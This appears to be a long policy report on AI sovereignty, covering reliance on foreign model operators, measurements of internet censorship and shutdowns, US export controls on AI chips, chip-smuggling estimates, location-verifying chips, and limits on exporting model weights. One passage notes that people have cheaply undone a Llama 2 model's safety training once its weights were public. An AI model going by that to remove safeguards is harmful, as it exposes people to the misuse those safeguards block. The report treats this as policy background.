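The operator is the most urgent weakness. If the US government ordered it to leave, the service could stop the same day, especially if the software managing the machines ran from the United States. Chilean police could seize the building, but they would need the passwords and people who understood the system. Chile could prepare by training its own engineers, keeping spare copies of the software and data, and practising a handover.

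Encryption would only partly protect Chile's data from the operator. Chile could keep the keys to its stored files so that the operator couldn't read them. But a model normally needs readable text to answer a question, so the operator might be able to see the text while the model is running. Some chips can protect data during processing, although Chile would then have to trust the chip's designer.

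Losing access to new chips would hurt more slowly. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so those already installed should keep working after a ban on further sales. Over several years, however, some would fail and the rest would fall behind newer chips, and no Chilean company could supply replacements.

China has the least immediate power in this example. Neither the Chinese government nor the developer can delete the downloaded model from Chile's computers, so it would keep working as long as Chile had machines to run it. If Chile had rented a hosted model instead, the provider or its government could have cut off access at once.

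Chile could therefore reduce its greatest short-term risk by hiring a local operator, or at least preparing one to take over, without making any chips. How long it could then manage alone would depend on what it uses AI for. A model that drafts replies to pension questions might remain useful for years, while one that defends government networks against hackers could be out of date within months.

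## Network measurements of how far the internet has split

A country can keep its data and servers at home and still exchange traffic with the rest of the world. People use "splinternet" for at least three ways that exchange can break down. A government may block particular sites and services. It may shut down all or part of the network for hours or months. Or a country may leave the common system of addresses and routes, so that its network would not connect to the others even without blocking. Blocking and shutdowns are now common, but there is little sign so far of any country leaving the common system.

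### Blocked sites and services

Researchers usually measure blocking by trying to open sites from inside the country. The Open Observatory of Network Interference gives volunteers an app that requests a list of sites and compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. A difference may mean that the internet provider blocked the site, but the site could also be broken or closed to visitors from that country. The app misses sites that aren't on its list, and it works worst where there are few volunteers. In Iran, for example, a handful of volunteers can't represent the whole country. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè note in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) that Iran has few places to test from, and that some of its networks censor almost everything they can while others censor very little.

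China's filter, often called the Great Firewall, works mainly at the links between Chinese and foreign networks. When someone looks up the address of a blocked site, the filter sends a false answer that arrives before the real one. If the browser already has the right address, the filter can read the site's name at the start of the connection and send both sides forged messages that close it. It also drops all traffic to some addresses.

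China's filter also sends false answers to queries from abroad, so researchers can test it from outside the country. In 2021 Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues reported testing about 411 million domain names a day for nine months. They found about 311,000 that China blocked, including some 41,000 that it seems to have blocked by accident because its rules were too broad. This count is a poor measure of how much people lose, since a blocked name could be Google or an abandoned blog. It also excludes content that Chinese platforms delete themselves. Blocking also varies within China. In 2025 Mingshi Wu and colleagues described a separate filter in Henan province that at one point blocked about ten times as many sites as the national one.

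Russia used to leave blocking to its internet providers, which did it unevenly. A 2019 law requires providers to install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials TSPU, which the regulator Roskomnadzor controls centrally. The equipment can slow a service as well as block it. Russia slowed Twitter in March 2021 to make the company take down activists' posts, as *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) recounts. The filter matched any domain name containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

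By July 2025, Russians could barely reach Instagram, Facebook or YouTube without a virtual private network (VPN), according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). In March 2026, the government began disrupting Telegram, a messaging platform with more than 95 million users, on a large scale, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026).

Some traffic still bypasses the filtering equipment. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes how Roskomnadzor checks a provider by trying to open a blocked site, usually YouTube. If the site opens and the equipment has no record of the connection, the provider has let traffic bypass it. By March 2026, courts in Moscow and St Petersburg were convicting providers for this. The cases are evidence that traffic is getting past the equipment and that Roskomnadzor can detect it.

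Whether people get around a block depends partly on whether they already used what it blocks. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimate that roughly half of Instagram's users in China kept using it after China blocked it in 2014. But when Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, nearly half never used it, and the others mostly ignored foreign news unless the researchers encouraged them to read it. Russia blocked services that people already relied on, and in a 2025 Levada Center poll, more than a third of Russians said they used a VPN. The true share may be higher because respondents have reasons not to admit it.

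Widespread evasion can also make a network harder for the state to protect. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, complained in September 2026 that filtering undermined the state's control of online security, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

### Shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Access Now includes an event only if there is good evidence that someone caused it deliberately. This makes the count fairly reliable but probably too low, because intent is often impossible to establish in the most repressive countries, as FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) points out.

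The events also vary widely in size. Access Now counts both TikTok's 14-hour absence from the United States and the Myanmar army cutting off a township during air strikes nearby. Its total includes 94 blocks of social media and messaging platforms, so it overlaps with ordinary blocking. In 18 cases the perpetrator was outside the affected country. Russian missiles that knock out Ukraine's power may take Ukrainians offline, but those outages don't result from Ukraine's control of its own network.

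How shutdowns are counted can greatly change a country's apparent record. Iraq's six exam-season shutdowns involved 36 separate nationwide cuts. The 2025 figures list 19 shutdowns for Russia, while the Russian monitoring group Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 local cuts to mobile internet in July 2025 alone. The figures list two for China, but the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) ranks it first by days spent under a shutdown, because of one very long-running case. The annual total is good evidence that shutdowns have become routine in many countries, but not of how much access people have lost.

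Traffic records measure the loss more directly. Companies such as Cloudflare and Kentik can measure how much data passes between a country and the networks they serve or monitor. Aceto and colleagues report that Iran's international traffic fell by about 90 percent during its war with Israel in June 2025. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, it fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. At first the authorities cut much of the domestic network as well. Traffic records alone can't show whether a government, a power failure or a broken cable caused a drop, and they mostly miss connections that stay inside the country.

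### Addresses and routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. Public collectors record these announcements, so anyone can check whether a country's addresses have disappeared from the world's routing tables.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that during Iran's 2019 shutdown, the share of the country's address blocks announced to the world fell from 85 to 55 percent. In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, the share stayed between 80 and 88 percent, which is about normal. The state company that runs Iran's main international gateway left the routes in place and discarded the traffic arriving on them.

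The longer of Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 lasted 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May. A service that scans the whole internet detected about 935,000 machines in the country at the start of the year and about 10,000 at the low point. Someone looking only at routing data would have thought Iran was online throughout.

Once access returned, the scans were misleading in the opposite direction, showing more than three times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested a sample of these addresses, they found that equipment at the gateway was faking replies, in many cases for machines that did not exist. Some apparently Iranian services had also seemed to survive the shutdown because their traffic went through foreign networks and bypassed the gateway. All these measurements were made from outside Iran, so they can't show how well its domestic network worked.

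Routing data can also show how a country arranges its links with its neighbours. In 2021, Loqman Salamatian and colleagues used such data to study Iran. They inferred that the government wanted a self-sufficient network with controlled borders, but also wanted to gain regional influence by carrying other countries' traffic. The second aim gives Iran a reason to stay in the common routing system.

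Russia has repeatedly tested whether its network could work without the global internet. Officials called a test in July 2023 a success, but the press reported that users had trouble reaching government services, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Combats Internet Freedom*. During a test in December 2024, people in Dagestan and some neighbouring regions lost access to many foreign services for about a day. Neither test shows that the whole country's network could work in isolation for long.

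The Russian government is also reorganising internet addresses to make isolation easier. In August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies to move sites on its approved list into separate blocks of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Providers could then use a much simpler rule to block everything else during a shutdown. By October the ministry was proposing to send all traffic from foreign domains through filtering equipment and limit how much of it each user could receive (The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали ограничить зарубежный интернет-трафик для россиян*, 2026).

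### Alignment or separation

Milton Mueller thinks "fragmentation" is the wrong word for all this. In his book *Will the Internet Fragment?*, he argues that governments are trying to align the flow of information with their borders. The Internet Society's *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) summarises his view that the real struggle is over national sovereignty. On this account, the technical base stays compatible while states control what passes over it. Mueller does not welcome this control. He sees ICANN as proof that internet users can govern shared functions, and he would like them to have their own sovereignty, an idea that Hill, in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, calls utopian.

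Others think some countries are going further. Peterstam writes in *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* that Russia appears to be trying to cut itself off from the global network. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) treats the cuts to mobile internet in Moscow that March as an early test of a Russian version of China's firewall. This is plausible, but the government did not fully explain the cuts, and a Chinese-style firewall would still fit Mueller's account.

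A country that had really separated from the internet might run its own directory of names, so that the same name led to one site in Moscow and an unrelated one in Paris. It might reuse addresses that already belong to machines abroad, adopt protocols that foreign equipment can't understand, or permanently give up most of its foreign links. The data would support Mueller if blocked countries kept their global addresses and routes, and if access returned as soon as the government changed a rule.

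By these tests, Mueller is right so far. Iran kept most of its routes through 86 days of near-total isolation, and access returned abruptly when the authorities allowed it. Russia's approved sites are moving to new but still ordinary internet addresses. China's firewall also depends on the common system, since it forges answers in the format everyone else uses.

But compatibility is a low standard, because the surviving routes did not help an Iranian who could not write to a sister in Sweden in April 2026. If shutdowns like this became permanent, the difference between alignment and separation would matter mainly to engineers. Mueller's account describes the mechanics well, but it makes Iran's position that April sound much closer to Germany's than it was.

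### Whether AI has the same reason to stay connected

The usual explanation for the shared base is that a network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, argued that its value grows with the square of the number of users, because *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If so, splitting a network into equal halves would halve the total value, since each half has about a quarter of the original pairs.

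In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that most of those pairs will never want to communicate, and suggested that value grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Splitting six billion users evenly would then destroy only about 3 percent of the value. Nobody knows which formula is more accurate, so the argument from network value is weaker than it sounds. It is stronger for small countries than for large ones. If Estonia left the internet, Estonians would lose almost everyone they could reach, while Chinese users would still have more than a billion people and their own platforms if China left.

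Another reason is that governments give up little by sharing the base, because they can block what they dislike and keep the connections that banks, airlines and exporters need. Cutting those connections hurts the state too. By October 2026 Russia's shutdowns were pushing state firms back to landline phones (Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026)). Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026) also argues that Russia made its internet more vulnerable to attack by concentrating infrastructure on its own territory.

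The argument from reach applies only weakly to AI. A telephone that can't call anyone is useless, but a model can translate a contract or find a software bug without being connected to other models. A commentary in Caixin Global suggests that AI could therefore split more deeply than the internet did, at least in hardware, while models would keep crossing borders because people can copy them. Both claims seem right, because a model that needs no connection to others is easier for a bloc to develop separately and also easier to use in another bloc.

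AI developers have other reasons to stay connected. Selling abroad spreads the cost of training over more customers, and using the same software tools and published research as everyone else saves work. But a government with enough money and a large enough home market can decide to do without these savings. International connections would matter more if AI agents came to do much of their business with one another. A purchasing agent that could not exchange offers or payments with foreign suppliers' agents would be worth less to its owner, so companies in rival blocs would have a reason to agree on common protocols, even if their models and chips had nothing else in common.

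## Trade and enforcement records on AI chips

A finished model can run without a connection to other models, but it needs chips, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a program. A country that wants more chips has to buy them, rent time on them or learn to make them, and very few companies know how to make good ones.

### The supply chain and the size of a training run

TSMC prints circuits designed by Nvidia and other companies onto silicon in layers, using lithography machines that work a little like slide projectors that shrink the picture. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest layers. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

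The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 70 percent in 2025. Nvidia's share of AI chips is less clear, because Weymouth's figure of 92 percent covers only graphics processors and leaves out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a little over half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in an average quarter that year. But a customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC's factories and on a company bound by American export law.

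Large training runs also take a lot of chips. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold several American rules have used to define a frontier model, in 90 days. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Each chip can then do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes.

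A building like that is hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate each building's power from the type, size and number of its visible cooling units. In one zone, the roofs had so few cooling towers that the buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings could support about 70 megawatts each, so the imaginary training run would fit inside one of them.

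Faster chips reduce the number needed. The same run would need only 13,000 chips if each were 2.5 times as fast as the H100, roughly the speed of Nvidia's recent chips. A developer could use even fewer by taking a year to finish the run, or could divide the work among several sites.

### American rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They targeted China's ability to make advanced chips as well as to buy them, according to a summary on JD Supra. The rule covered powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips.

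A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules, and connection speed no longer decided whether a chip needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it poor for training but quite good for running finished models. In December 2024 the Bureau also restricted fast memory and more chipmaking equipment. Software companies had once responded to encryption controls by selling the weaker version to everyone, but Nvidia's Chinese market was big enough to justify separate products, so Americans still got the better chips.

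In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world. It exempted many sales to close allies and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

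The new administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the government would take a 25 percent fee. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in graphics processors, could sell its MI325X on the same terms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

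The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such licences by default, but would now consider each application on its merits. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China at half its shipments to American customers and require buyers to screen the people who use the chips remotely. The H200 was by then a generation old, so the policy still kept Nvidia's best chips from China but gave up the earlier aim of denying China anything close to them.

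### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

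The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this, or at least to require a licence for it. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The rule does not redefine renting as an export.

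The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule simply by asking no questions. An operator that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which should exclude much of the computing behind TikTok's feed.

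Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to finish the 90-day training run. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training, including capacity that a company might rent to serve a chatbot or test ideas.

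Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese customer might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, but those chips would be of little use for a single large training run, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". One is Nscale, a London company that rents chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). ByteDance once provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue. Nscale needs American permission to serve a Chinese customer from Norway because of where its chips came from and because it will presumably want more of them.

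The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the seller files certain reports. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm could. BIS lists possible penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS does not set out the evidence against each country.

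Singapore was studying the details of the new US rule within a day or so of its release, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Malaysia had announced on 12 November, just before the rule came out, that it was considering its own law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, also quotes a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia. If Malaysia passes such a law, its inspectors will help the United States enforce chip controls on site.

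BIS may still change the rule, since it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. There are no data yet on whether Chinese companies have lost much rented capacity, and how much they lose will depend heavily on how many licences officials grant.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a direct count of the chips smuggled into China. Usually, a buyer in a permitted country orders them and sends them on. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate extrapolates from known cases, so it depends on the unknown fraction of smuggling that is detected.

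Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and draws on more evidence. Indictments and investigative journalism pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips provide it. After allowing for undetected cases, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power.

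Trade records offer a separate check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could also arise because China records imports by where the goods were made, and servers made in Malaysia may have travelled through a third country. At about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the gap would represent around 90,000 chips. That is well below Epoch's total, so if both estimates are roughly right, most smuggled chips took other routes or appeared in neither country's records.

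In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Johnson reports that American policymakers are also scrutinising Megaspeed, a company said to have arranged $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China.

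Changes in US policy can make enforcement cases look odd. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

Prosecution is slow and relies on someone noticing. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for credible information (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This seems sensible because a large diversion needs salespeople, shippers and accountants, any of whom could report it.

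### What the controls have done to China's computing power

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus runs about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together they provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that was the world's largest in November 2026. They identified only two other Chinese sites that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

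Comparing one pair of buildings can't measure a national gap, because China might spread its chips over more sites. Horinger also provides little evidence about smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, because its estimated stock is all Huawei's. But production figures also suggest a gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, they estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

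Export controls probably explain a good part of this gap. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own such machines before 2030, and they expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then. But TSMC and Nvidia already led their Chinese competitors before 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

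Even a gap this large doesn't stop China from training a frontier model by the 10²⁶ standard. If Horinger's chips worked together as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier example, they could finish a 10²⁶ run in about 36 days. Colossus 2 could do it in less than three days. The controls limit how many such runs Chinese developers can do, how many failed experiments they can tolerate and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

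Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Chinese developers stayed remarkably close to the American frontier for two years with the help of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models. Restricting computing power doesn't necessarily restrict capability by the same amount.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the restrictions while he was in charge. Opponents usually argue that the restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Before the restrictions, Nvidia supplied 90 percent of China's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese engineers wrote their software for Nvidia's chips, so Huawei had few customers to learn from. Once Nvidia's best chips were off the market there, those engineers had a reason to make Huawei's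 chips work.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after repeated failures. By December 2026 DeepSeek had reported that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is progress, but running a finished model is easier than training one because each copy of the model needs far fewer chips working together.

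The argument is weaker on what China would have done without the controls. China was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry in 2014. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after the US had allowed its sale again. China wanted to replace Nvidia anyway, and the controls mostly affected how urgently it tried to do so.

A ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on selling lithography machines keeps Huawei from supplying them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad for lack of supply. When a company already sells everything it can make, extra customers raise its profits but not its output that year. It can invest those profits, though, so the market that the chip ban protects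 for Huawei may matter more over a decade than it does now.

For now, China's chip shortage also protects American leverage in other countries. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that can't get a licence for Nvidia's chips has little prospect of buying many from Huawei instead.

### Chips that report their location

An exporter usually knows where it delivered a chip but not where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025, would require advanced American chips to have a way to verify their location.

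The leading proposal uses a message's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

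Timing a chip's response should be harder to fool than internet geolocation. A website visitor can use a VPN to show a foreign IP address. A chip's owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The scheme depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. An owner could also disconnect the chip. Officials would then know only that it had stopped responding, which would be a reason to visit the data centre but wouldn't prove smuggling.

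The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that verification would let the government approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* makes a similar case. GeoComply sells location checks to online betting companies, so it has both expertise in the subject and a commercial interest in it.

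The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new feature to compromise the systems that run on the chips. The risk depends on the feature's design. A program that only answers timing messages is less dangerous than one that can also change how the chip works.

Customers may not trust that distinction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia has since built optional software that can help data centre owners verify where their chips are, but it opposes compulsory controls inside the chip. If foreign buyers come to believe that American chips are used to monitor them, the substitution problem gets worse.

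The bill has moved slowly. The July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Commerce Department set standards for chip security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill. It had not become law by then.

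Even a perfect location check would not prevent companies from renting chips abroad. A chip confirmed to be in Malaysia could be rented to a company in Beijing, so the government also needs the customer checks in the November rule.

### Chips and the four conditions

American jurisdiction over AI chips is unusually broad. Nvidia and Broadcom are American companies, and US export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope. The United States has less direct control over ASML, which needs a Dutch licence to export its best chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has never allowed one to go to China, but it could change that policy. Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the chip supply chain, is partly meant to keep such partners together.

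Substitute chips are scarce for now, especially outside China. They could become easier to get within a decade if Huawei and SMIC improve faster than Somala and Bye expect, but better engineering wouldn't create a substitute for a .com name.

The weak point in enforcing chip controls has been identifying who ends up with the chips. Yahoo could see a French visitor's IP address on every visit, while a chip seller may receive no information about its product after delivery. The November rule requires sellers and data centres to identify the real customer, and location checks could let them track the hardware, but neither measure has much of a record yet.

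By Epoch's median estimate of leakage, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 could support about twenty of the 90-day training runs at once if one developer had them all. That is far too much leakage if the policy is meant to keep China from training any frontier model, but tolerable if it is meant to keep China's total computing power well below America's. Rented chips and licensed H200s may end up mattering more to that second goal than smuggled chips, and the government can reduce both by refusing licences, without having to catch smugglers.

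## Evidence on whether states can hold back model weights

A shortage of chips limits who can train and run large models, but it does little to stop a finished model from being sent elsewhere. A model with 2 trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each weight is stored in one byte. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer that file in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

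Running the model is harder, because the chips need to hold the whole file in memory for the model to respond at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 15 of them. Even at the price of the older H100, 15 chips would cost more than half a million dollars. A user can round each weight to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality, and the file then fits on eight chips. Someone who needs the model only occasionally can rent the chips by the hour.

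Developers already publish models of this size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model in the world, according to the *People's Daily* website (2026). By the same arithmetic, it takes about 6.2 hours to copy and 20 chips to run.

### Before and after publication

A developer can guard weights it hasn't published, and the large size of the file helps. If a company limits data leaving the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy 2 terabytes, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in May 2025. But in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed 38 types of attack and doubted that companies could soon withstand the most capable states without government help.

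Sharing even a few copies of a model's weights makes them harder to hold back. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept making copies. In January 2024 an early version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral said an overenthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked it.

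Once weights are public, removing the original file achieves little. The developer can't add safeguards to other people's copies, and users can remove the ones it built in. Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). Some safeguards last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then resisted considerable efforts to teach it the subject. Developers have to filter the data before training, so a government that wants this done has to act before then too.

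### The American classification

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework created an American export-control category for model weights, 4E091. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for many transfers by companies from the United States and close allies. The category also covered some weights that foreign developers produced with advanced American chips.

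The category excluded published weights. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever open models improved. If the best open model was a few months behind the best closed one, only closed models from roughly the last few months would have needed a licence.

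The Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework, so 4E091 never became a working control. When the Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it sent a directive to that one company.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed going further. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce and science ministries' *Announcement No. 48* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry called this a routine revision that targets no particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

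The numerical thresholds are in an annex. Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that the draft would restrict a large model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for capability. The draft would also restrict models trained on "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data", an even more sensitive category. Rong lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

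A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid and adjusts as models improve, but a company may not know its model's rank until outsiders have tested it, and by then it may have published the weights. The ministry's spokesperson promised to take outdated technologies off the list, so officials evidently expect the numbers to need changing.

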